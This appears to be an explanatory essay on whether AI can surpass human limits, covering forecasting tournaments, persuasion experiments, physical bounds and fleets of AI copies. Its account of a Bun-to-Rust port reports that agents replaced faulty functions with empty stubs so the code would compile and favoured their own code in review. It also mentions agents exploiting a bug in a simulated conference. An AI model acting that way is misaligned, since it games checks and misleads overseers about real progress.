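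Even if people are close to the best possible performance, the remaining improvement may still matter. If one mistake ruins a plan, a planner who gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the figure is about 693. The second planner is only 0.9 percentage points more accurate per step, but can attempt projects ten times as long with the same chance of success. The effect is smaller in work where people notice their mistakes and correct them, which includes most engineering.

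The claim about tools seems the weaker half of Chollet's argument. Towell points out that a notebook extends how much a person can store, but not how much they can consider at once. Someone who writes down 500 variables still has to think about them roughly seven at a time, and will miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. His example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on interactions among many units in its chain, and researchers had spent decades trying to predict it with supercomputers before AlphaFold.

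Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is an external tool, since people built it and now use it. But if tools include AI systems that do what people cannot, his argument implies only that people will share the benefit, not that there is a limit on what AI can do.

### Limits that come from biology

Yudkowsky and Soares start from physics. On the page about the limits of superintelligence that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire about 100 times a second. They then suppose that reproducing the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence. Taking the transistor speed as $10^9$ operations a second, a digital mind could still think this many times faster than a person:

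$$\frac{10^9}{100 \times 1{,}000} = 10{,}000$$

The figure of 1,000 is an assumption that covers the information in a spike but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares say there is no consensus about how much computation that would take, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand further sequential steps. They present the calculation as a statement about what is physically possible, so it is not a forecast of how fast any particular AI will run.

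Chollet could accept all of this, since he already grants that machines are faster. The disagreement is about whether tools give people the same advantage. A calculator does arithmetic very quickly, but its user still has to decide what to calculate and what the answer means, and no available device makes a human brain do that ten thousand times faster.

Sotala addresses quality more directly by dividing expertise into recognising patterns and simulating what will happen next. In one of his examples, a firefighter ordered his crew out of a burning house, although he could not have explained why at the time. The floor then collapsed into a basement fire he had not known about. He had recognised that the fire did not fit the pattern of a kitchen fire, because it was too hot, too quiet and hardly affected by water. With longer to think, he might have worked out the cause by mental simulation.

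Sotala cites Klein's estimate that people's mental simulations involve around three causal factors and six steps. One professor used just three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less sophisticated experts could name only two and relied mostly on ideology. Computer models can handle tens of thousands of variables, though each usually covers one narrow subject. Sotala suggests that an AI that could flexibly combine such models would have an advantage over people, and that adding even a few relevant factors might help a lot.

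In a chaotic system, considering more factors would soon stop helping. But the professor's main mistake was expecting the Polish government to close unproductive plants as ruthlessly as it had promised. A planner who could consider more factors at once might have allowed for the government's likely caution.

Sotala also lists limits on human brains that are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, including the width of the birth canal, the energy that neurons consume, the slowness of their signals, and the growing share of a larger brain that has to go to wiring. He sees no obvious reason why the benefits of intelligence should begin to run out at just the level these limits allow. This is a reasonable argument that people are probably not at the optimum, but it doesn't establish how far away they are, and the distance could differ greatly between tasks.

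As evidence from within the human range, he cites a long study of exceptionally talented young people in the United States. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 3% of the highest quarter later gained tenure at a leading university, compared with 0.4% of the lowest quarter. Those in the highest quarter were also about twice as likely to hold a patent (7.5% against 3.8%). Ability evidently still matters near the top of the human range. But tenured places are scarce, so a modest difference in the quality of people's work could produce a large difference in tenure rates.

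### Regularities too complex for people

Smith has some sympathy with Chollet's view. On Noahpinion, he recalls having suggested that people may be near the theoretical maximum at everyday judgment. He writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao sounds like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to have lunch. An AI might never be much better at this kind of judgment than a thoughtful friend. But this limit also depends on information. A service with records of a person's last thousand meals might choose lunch better than any friend without being more intelligent.

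Smith's main reply to Chollet concerns "cloud laws", his term for regularities that technology could exploit but that are too diffuse and complicated for a person to grasp or explain. He gives language as an example. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication and made little progress. Language models then learned to write like people, without anyone fully understanding how they do it. Smith suggests that plasma, turbulent air and perhaps whole economies might be similar.

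If so, putting more people on a problem would help less than Chollet expects. Scientists can pool their findings only by putting them into words or equations that their colleagues can follow, and a law describing clouds might no longer hold once it was simplified that much. An AI could use the whole pattern without having to explain it.

This is speculative, and language may be an unusually favourable case. People produce it, use its patterns without effort, and have written down an enormous amount of it, none of which is true of plasma. A reader commenting on Noahpinion adds that engineers already control many systems without detailed laws, using simple devices that measure a deviation and quickly correct it. The reader thinks AI has so far brought only marginal benefits here, for example in fusion reactors. But the comment also suggests a way around chaos, because a system that can keep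 correcting small errors doesn't need a long forecast.

### Two limits in engineering

In some parts of engineering, physics or mathematics sets a limit that people can compare with current practice. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that a communication channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry data reliably. For a channel with bandwidth $B$, signal power $S$ and random noise of power $N$, the maximum in bits per second is

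$$C = B\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

Engineers approach the Shannon limit by using error-correcting codes, which add redundant data so that the receiver can repair mistakes. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung, David Forney and colleagues designed a code that in theory comes within 0.0045 decibels of the limit for its type of channel, so it would need only about 0.1% more signal power than a perfect code. In simulations, a simpler version with blocks of ten million bits came within 0.04 decibels, or about 1%.

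Practical systems often use shorter blocks to avoid delay, which leaves them further from Shannon's limit. Even so, a superhuman AI could gain very little by inventing a better long code. To send much more data, it would have to change the channel, for instance by adding antennas or replacing radio with optical fibre.

Computing has a much larger margin. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature:

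$$kT\ln 2 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules at room temperature}$$

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and can perform about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second, or roughly $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation. That is about 240 million times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit. This ratio overstates the chip's inefficiency, because an arithmetic operation erases many bits. If each operation erased 10,000 bits, the chip would still use about 24,000 times the minimum. Newer chips are more efficient, but they have not come close to closing this gap.

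Engineers could probably not use all of this margin. Random heat disturbs circuits that run near the limit, so reliable circuits need extra energy, and moving data along wires uses still more. The Landauer limit leaves room for much better computers, but it doesn't show how soon they could exist, because someone would still have to design and manufacture them. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* criticises a scenario in which an AI goes from the capability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within hours or days.

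Physics can limit some improvements to a product more tightly than others. If a jet engine already turned 40% of the energy in its fuel into useful work, conservation of energy would prevent any new design from cutting the fuel needed for that work by more than 60%. It places no similar limit on how cheap the engine could be or how rarely its blades crack. A superhuman engineer might therefore improve an engine's price or reliability far more than its fuel consumption.

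### Open mathematical problems

Mathematics provides some of the most direct evidence of room above the best human performance, because an open problem is one that nobody has solved. In 2026 Smith reported on Noahpinion that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, open for 87 years. He added that AI had settled an important question in quantum cryptography, and that the best models could almost easily solve some of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The DeepMind report on superintelligence also lists an AI proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations.

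The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. At each point, the map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space. The conjecture was that if this determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

Smith reports the result second-hand and does not say who checked it, though he mentions that Tao used AI to help understand the solution. A disproof by counterexample would be fairly easy to check. A mathematician could use software to calculate the determinant and then confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which makes the map impossible to undo. A long proof, such as one about the Navier–Stokes equations, needs either experts to read it or a program to verify each step. Such programs can also fail, as shown by the bug that AI agents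 exploited in DeepMind's simulated conference. Smith does not say how the cryptography result or the solutions to the Erdős problems were checked, so his account is weaker evidence for those.

If the results hold, people had not exhausted what could be discovered from existing mathematical knowledge without new experiments. The size of the gap is harder to judge. Some of Erdős's problems may have stayed open because few mathematicians spent much time on them, and a list of successes leaves out the problems that the models failed to solve. An AI might also succeed by making an enormous number of attempts, without any single idea that a good mathematician couldn't have had.

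The Jacobian conjecture attracted many attempted proofs over the decades, often with subtle errors, so neglect is a poor explanation for why it went unresolved for so long. But if the conjecture is false, the people trying to prove it were looking for a proof that doesn't exist. An AI that simply looked for a counterexample would have had an advantage over them that didn't depend on deeper reasoning.

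## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of the human limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe that people already perform near the limit of what is possible in many fields. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they made predictions about two fields where others could test this claim. They predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

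Their reason is irreducible error, which no amount of skill can remove. Computers are far better than people at chess because fast calculation is a large advantage there, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is true of few real-world tasks. In forecasting and persuasion, they expect chance to limit performance, and they think skilled people are already close to that limit. They admit that the prediction is not fully precise. For example, it is unclear how much allowance to make for poorly calibrated forecasters, for whom events they call 80% likely don't happen about 80% of the time. They also don't say how large a lead would be "meaningful".

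### The AI Futures Project's reply

The writer Scott Alexander and his colleagues, who had published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They agree that some error is unavoidable, but see no reason why the limit should fall at the human level.

Alexander and his colleagues point out that people have repeatedly surpassed forecasters who might have looked like the best possible. In 1980 an observer would probably have chosen professional pundits as the best. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then began to study forecasting statistically and identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better than anyone before them. In 2010 individual superforecasters would have looked like the limit, and in 2020 teams of them would have. Meanwhile the forecasting platform Metaculus had developed better ways to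 combine many people's predictions. Alexander and his colleagues concede that there may not be much room left for improvement, and they find it more plausible that forecasting is near its maximum than that, say, energy generation is.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. They say they never meant that irreducible error was fixed. Better polling makes elections more predictable, and people can learn to use the new data, perhaps with help from AI. They claim that forecasting has a fairly simple structure, so a trained team with modest software can extract nearly all the predictive value from the available information. A huge amount of extra computation would then add little, unlike in chess.

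The history of forecasting fits both views, because people surpassed earlier forecasters through training, better methods and tools, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor say people improve. But their answer also makes the prediction harder to test, because an AI system can hardly get far ahead of a human team that may consult it. The original wording, with its "simple automated tools", is easier to compare with evidence.

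### What judgment and information are worth

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 that it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event's chance on the available information is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

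Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything the forecasters know. The best possible forecast is 70%, and its expected score is 0.21. A forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22, so perfect judgment improves the score by only 0.01.

Now suppose a better poll separates elections like this one into two equal groups. The candidate's chance is 95% in one group and 45% in the other. The best expected scores are 0.0475 and 0.2475, so the average falls to about 0.15. The poll lowers the expected score about six times as much as correcting the ten-point error does.

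Superior skill at forecasting may therefore lie mostly in finding information. An AI that won this way would have lowered the irreducible error without disproving that it exists, and Narayanan and Kapoor could say that a good human team would have found the poll too. In the time available, a team might find as much as the AI for one election but not for a thousand.

Small differences in judgment are also hard to detect, because luck affects every result. Distinguishing the 70% forecaster from the 60% forecaster with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) would take about 340 independent elections of this kind. Most contests between people and AI have far fewer questions.

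### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. The organisers generate the rest automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics. All the questions are about events that have not yet happened, so the answers can't be in a model's training data.

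The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best AI models trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points, or about one year of progress. The institute extrapolated that the models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. A test comparing its accuracy with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal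 accuracy. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. These often require judgment about unusual events, whereas the automatically generated questions favour a machine that can look up a lot of data.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, which weakens this comparison. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It interprets the results as showing that AI matches the superforecasters rather than outperforms them.

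*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists further objections, though its publisher, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. One is that many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. Another is that if enough AI systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance.

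*The copier line* raises a different problem, which is that ForecastBench entrants see the current market price before they forecast. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than they would have by copying that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A market price is roughly what a large group of people with simple tools produces, so this result supports Narayanan and Kapoor, though bots now trade in these markets too. Their prediction is about geopolitics, but even on ForecastBench's broader mix of questions, no result so far shows an AI clearly ahead of trained people.

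Claims that AI had matched superforecasters date from before 2026. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* reported that its system's results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. But a later review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, concluded that nobody had tested such claims rigorously enough to rule out noise or leakage. Leakage can happen when researchers test a system on past questions and its web searches turn up the answers.

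### Bots against professional forecasters

A fairer test gives people and AI the same questions at the same time. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI models would overtake its Pro Forecasters, a selected group with strong records, by the middle of 2027. Its spring tournament suggested that specialised bots were already close to the Pro Forecasters' level.

From January to April 2026, Metaculus had ten Pros and a large field of bots forecast the same 99 questions, without letting the bots see the Pros' answers. The organisers chose the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions, then combined each side's forecasts into a team prediction. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, bots had scored −20.03 on 93 questions. The scores are logarithmic, so very roughly, the 2025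 bots gave 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened, and the 2026 bots about 1% less.

This contest comes closest to the terms Narayanan and Kapoor set, because it pitted a team of trained people against AI on new questions. But the questions ranged well beyond geopolitics, and included how many cars Tesla would deliver. The organisers also used a formula to combine the Pros' forecasts, and a team that debated each answer might have done better. The Pros won by a margin too small to mean much, so the result doesn't contradict the prediction. Individually, the Pros did better than that margin suggests, with nine of the ten finishing above every bot.

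In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the summer Metaculus Cup, and people came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, so either strong forecasting systems have become cheap to build or luck strongly affected the rankings.

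The Cup does not meet the terms of the prediction, because people entered as individuals rather than as teams and were not necessarily the world's best. Points went to whoever was closest for longest, which favours a bot that can update its forecasts day and night. Still, few people would have expected this result a year earlier.

Some developers have also made money. One of those behind the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That return is harder to interpret than a tournament result because it was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and the best returns among so many traders will always include some very lucky ones.

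None of these results shows a lead close to the one that chess programs have over people. In the spring tournament, the Pros' team did better than the bots' team on 64% of the questions. But both sides of the argument should have expected a stage of parity like the one in 2026. AI systems will catch up and then stay about level if people are near the limit, and will keep improving past them if people are not. The next few rounds should be more informative. They include a new set of superforecaster predictions that the Forecasting Research Institute planned for autumn 2026.

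### Where the bots' advantage comes from

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, attributes the bots' success to research rather than judgment. He thinks AI judgment is generally worse than a person's, but that a model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

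This fits the example of the better poll. It also casts doubt on the contrast with chess, because speed seems to matter in forecasting after all. A person could have read the Ethiopian results, but forecasters in a long tournament rarely have time to do that for a single question. The advantage would presumably shrink on a question important enough for a team to spend a month on it.

The tournaments also leave out some of the forecasts a planner most needs, such as conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if somebody takes a particular action. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. An AI could therefore match the best people at predicting an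 election and still be worse at predicting how a government would respond to a threat. Forecasts over decades are also missing, because nobody has had time to test AI on them.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The evidence for an AI lead is clearer in persuasion than in forecasting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

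The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers, competitive debaters, and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the positions themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

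| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

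Hackenburg and colleagues then invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching did not produce a statistically significant improvement in their results. They trailed the AI models in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 points after it.

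The gap disappeared when the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Without those limits, the models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limits, the difference between the models and the coached debaters was zero (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points), and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

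So the models were probably no better than a champion debater at choosing what to say in fifty words, and they won by saying much more in the same time. This is a practical advantage wherever people will read long messages, but it gives little reason to expect a smarter model to discover arguments nobody can resist.

The conditions also favoured AI in some ways. The researchers blocked copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, but this also stopped debaters from pasting in prepared paragraphs. A folder of ready-made answers is the kind of simple tool that Narayanan and Kapoor allow for. Canvassers, who usually meet people in person, had to type. An experiment with teams of debaters and a library of prepared text would test the prediction better, and might well produce a smaller gap.

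### Acting against one's own interest

Participants give up nothing when they change an opinion about policy, so the first three experiments do not test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. In the fourth, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

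The ratio is more than three to one, but the sacrifice is tiny. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test in which people could give up a £20 bonus. People often give to charity voluntarily, so a donation is weak evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into something dangerous or ruinous. By their standard, the prediction about persuasion remains untested. A proper test would require trying to persuade people to harm themselves in some way, which an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve.

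The results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained people were near the limit of how far a text conversation can change someone's opinions, the AI models could not have changed opinions one and a half times as much as they did. Self-interest may impose a separate limit, since a person who stands to lose their savings has more reason to check what they hear. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, but those participants had little reason to try.

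Most of the effect also wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not detectable. In the donation experiment, persuasion had no detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later. An AI that needed a person's cooperation for a year would therefore have to keep talking to them, and the researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or strengthen it.

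## What many fast copies of one system add

In the persuasion experiments, AI models beat champion debaters mostly by saying more in the same time. Supporters of the third premise expect speed and volume to matter in most kinds of work. In the strongest version of their argument, an AI no cleverer than one expert could outperform whole organisations, because many fast copies of it could run at once and share knowledge.

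### Six advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones. All of them grow with computing power, while a human brain stays much the same.

1. **Input and output speed.** A current language model can take in several books in seconds.
2. **Internal processing speed.** More computing power can make one line of thought run faster, or let a system follow many at once.
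3. **Working memory and memorisation.** Models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
4. **Substrate independence.** A system can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running.
5. **Lossless replication.** An operator can copy a system along with everything it has learned, and can pause it or restore it from a backup.
6. **Sharing of experience.** Copies can exchange complete records of what they saw and did. If they are similar enough, they can also share the raw adjustments that training makes to a model.

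An AI system can be copied, an advantage that human organisations most plainly lack. If an engine maker loses its best turbine engineer, a successor may need decades to learn as much. An AI company could start a thousand copies of its best AI engineer and switch most of them off later the same week.

The DeepMind researchers also mention disadvantages. Analogue hardware could in principle use less energy than digital computers. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions because they communicate so slowly that they have to compress what they know. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to form such abstractions, and it is unclear whether training on human writing makes up for this.

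### A firm made of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes what a company might do with these advantages in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He assumes AI workers that can do basically anything a person can, and argues that their main advantage would come from being digital rather than being smarter. He is 25% sure the picture is roughly right.

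A company can spread the cost of training an AI over thousands of copies, so it could afford to give each one the equivalent of several doctorates and decades of case studies. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign it to a thousand projects. Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Because these copies would all have the same goals, he thinks the firm would no longer have to worry about employees who pursue their own.

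The second step is merging, in which a central AI that Patel calls "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and absorb what each one learned from its customers and engineering decisions. It might learn from them through written summaries, direct exchange of internal representations, or edits to its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for this system, because a single good strategic decision might be worth billions.

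An AI firm could copy its staff and methods into a new industry, which exceptional companies cannot do today because they are made of people. Patel still expects markets to play a role, since a firm that plans everything internally can lose touch with what customers want.

Copying is better supported than merging, because AI companies already run many copies of each model, while continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training) is still an open problem. If copies can share lessons only by writing them down, they do what people already do, only faster. Patel himself suggests in a footnote that an AI firm might want to keep its internal messages short, since having to compress a thought can improve it. Lawrence makes a similar point.

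### Counting the workforce

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of an AI engineer, each of which thinks ten times as fast as a person. A copy can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. In hours of human work, the copies are equivalent to this many employees:

$$100{,}000 \times 10 \times \frac{168}{40} = 4{,}200{,}000$$

DeepMind's standard for superintelligence involves outperforming 200,000 years of expert work. The copies would put in that many working years in about 17 days, but their work would not necessarily be as good.

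The calculation multiplies the speed of each copy by the number of copies. Each copy does 42 weeks of human work in a week, which helps even when a problem needs one long chain of reasoning. Having 100,000 copies helps only if the company can divide the work or has many separate jobs to do.

A company can partly trade the number of copies it runs for the speed of each copy. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his influential 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that by 2027 an AI company could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, with each copy thinking about five times as fast as a person. The company could instead run a million copies that each think about 100 times as fast as a person. He assumed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, where a token is a word or part of a word, and he meant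 the result as a rough demonstration that such numbers are plausible.

All these calculations treat an hour of an AI's running time, adjusted for speed, as an hour of useful work. A large software project from 2026 makes it possible to compare running time with useful work.

### The Bun port

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how he used copies of Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, his tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, into a new programming language in 11 days in May. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it had recurring crashes and memory leaks. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, which catches many such mistakes automatically. The DeepMind report lists this translation among recent AI achievements.

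Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the story. But the software developer Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation. He found the names of 563 Rust files inside a released copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on Bun.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide based on the discussion. After a trial on three files, he ran the system on all 1,448. He used about 50 workflows, scripts that repeatedly hand tasks to agents, and about 64 copies of Claude ran at once at the peak. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. Sumner monitored the output, and when something went wrong, he generally changed the instructions instead of fixing the code himself.

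Some of the problems came from running so many copies together. Within two minutes, agents were undoing one another's work with commands that affected everyone's files. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four separate working areas. At another stage, agents told to make the program compile (turn into something a computer can run) replaced faulty functions with empty ones. He also found that copies were biased towards getting their own code accepted, so he had others review it. Patel may therefore be too optimistic in expecting copies of one mind to have no conflicting aims.

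Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year, or roughly 6,200 working hours. If all 64 copies ran throughout, they used about 16,900 hours, so each hour of a copy's time replaced about 22 minutes of an engineer's. The copies also produced 690 million tokens, or about 680 a minute each, which is nearly seven times Aschenbrenner's figure for human thought. Comparing token rates would therefore greatly overstate how much engineering work each copy replaced.

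These figures are rough, because Sumner's estimate of the human effort is a guess and some copies were probably idle at times, though idle copies would lower both figures by the same proportion. Part of the difference also arises because most of the agents were checking or correcting work instead of writing it. Even so, the comparison suggests that counts like the 4.2 million could be too high by a factor of ten or more, at least for 2026 models. The practical advantage was still large, since the project finished about 33 times faster than Sumner thinks a human team would have.

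The work was unusually easy to divide. The old program already specified what the new one should do, so agents could translate different files without first agreeing on a design. When the first full draft failed to compile, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which Sumner's workflows divided among the 64 copies. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on Zig or Rust, so the copies could check their own work. None of these aids existed when Bun was first designed. Work on a jet engine would fall somewhere in between, because the engine's parts have separate drawings but depend heavily on one another.

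### What the copies cost

The port used about $165,000 of computing at the prices Anthropic charges outside customers. That is about $10 an hour for each copy if all 64 ran throughout, or $55,000 for each year of engineering work the copies replaced. At $55,000 each, the work of 4.2 million engineers would cost about $230 billion a year. A very large company might pay that for an enormously valuable project, but not for most of its work.

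However, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year. If that continued for three years, the $230 billion would fall to about $3.6 billion. The saving applies only to work that a 2026 model can already do. More advanced models may need much more computing power. A company whose opponents use the best model available, such as one defending its network against hackers, may have to keep paying for that model too.

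The supply of chips also limits the number of copies, whatever the price. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5 times a year, while the cost of running a model at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many copies each year if AI companies used all the growth to run more copies of equally capable models. They could instead run fewer, smarter models, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think would often achieve more.

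In AI research, the copies and their experiments would also compete for chips. Aschenbrenner thinks this is probably the most important bottleneck on automated research, and guesses that a million times as much research effort would speed up progress only about tenfold. He says the best objection he has heard came from James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning don't contribute more to the leading laboratories' progress. One answer is that academics lack both those laboratories' chips and their unpublished knowledge. Copies inside a laboratory would have that knowledge but would still have to share the chips.

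### Work that has to happen in order

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the parts of a job that nobody can divide limit how much extra processors can help. Suppose that a share $s$ of a job has to happen in sequence and that $N$ copies can split the rest evenly. Amdahl's law says that they finish this many times faster than one copy would:

$$\frac{1}{s+\dfrac{1-s}{N}}$$

If 5% of the work must be done in sequence, 100 copies finish about 17 times faster than one. A hundred thousand copies finish just under 20 times faster, and 20 times is the limit for any number of copies. Aschenbrenner similarly notes that after a company automates 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck. If people still did that 30% at their old pace, the whole job could go at most 3.3 times faster.

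The port of Bun to Rust shows how early sequential work can limit the gain from more copies. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the parallel translation took about two of the 11 days. Even if unlimited copies had translated every file instantly, the project would still have taken about nine days unless the later stages also got faster. Those stages included a good deal of parallel work, but agents could not test the program until it compiled, and they found some faults only after fixing others.

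One way around Amdahl's limit is to use faster copies. If the sequential part of a job consists of thinking, copies that think ten times as fast raise the ceiling from 20 to 200, but they don't help if the sequential part is an engine test that has to run for a thousand hours. The other way is to take on more jobs. A company with 100,000 copies could put 100 of them on each of a thousand projects and finish every project about 17 times sooner than with one copy each, though it would get much less from them if it had only one urgent project.

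### Copies that make the same mistakes

Organisations often ask several experts the same question because their errors partly cancel. Copies of one model had the same training and may share the same misconceptions. Suppose that $n$ copies estimate how long a turbine blade will last. Each copy's error has variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared size of the error, if the copies are right on average), and the errors of any two copies have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average estimate is

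$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and 100 copies reduce the variance to 1% of its original value. If $\rho$ is 0.5, ten copies reduce it to 55%, and even an unlimited number can't reduce it below 50%. At that limit, the typical error is only about 29% smaller. Averaging the answers of two independent experts of the same ability would also halve the variance.

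The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. The real figure would vary with the task, and an operator could lower it by giving the copies different data or methods. Human experts also make correlated errors, since they read the same textbooks, so the copies are at a disadvantage only if their errors are more correlated than those of the people they replace.

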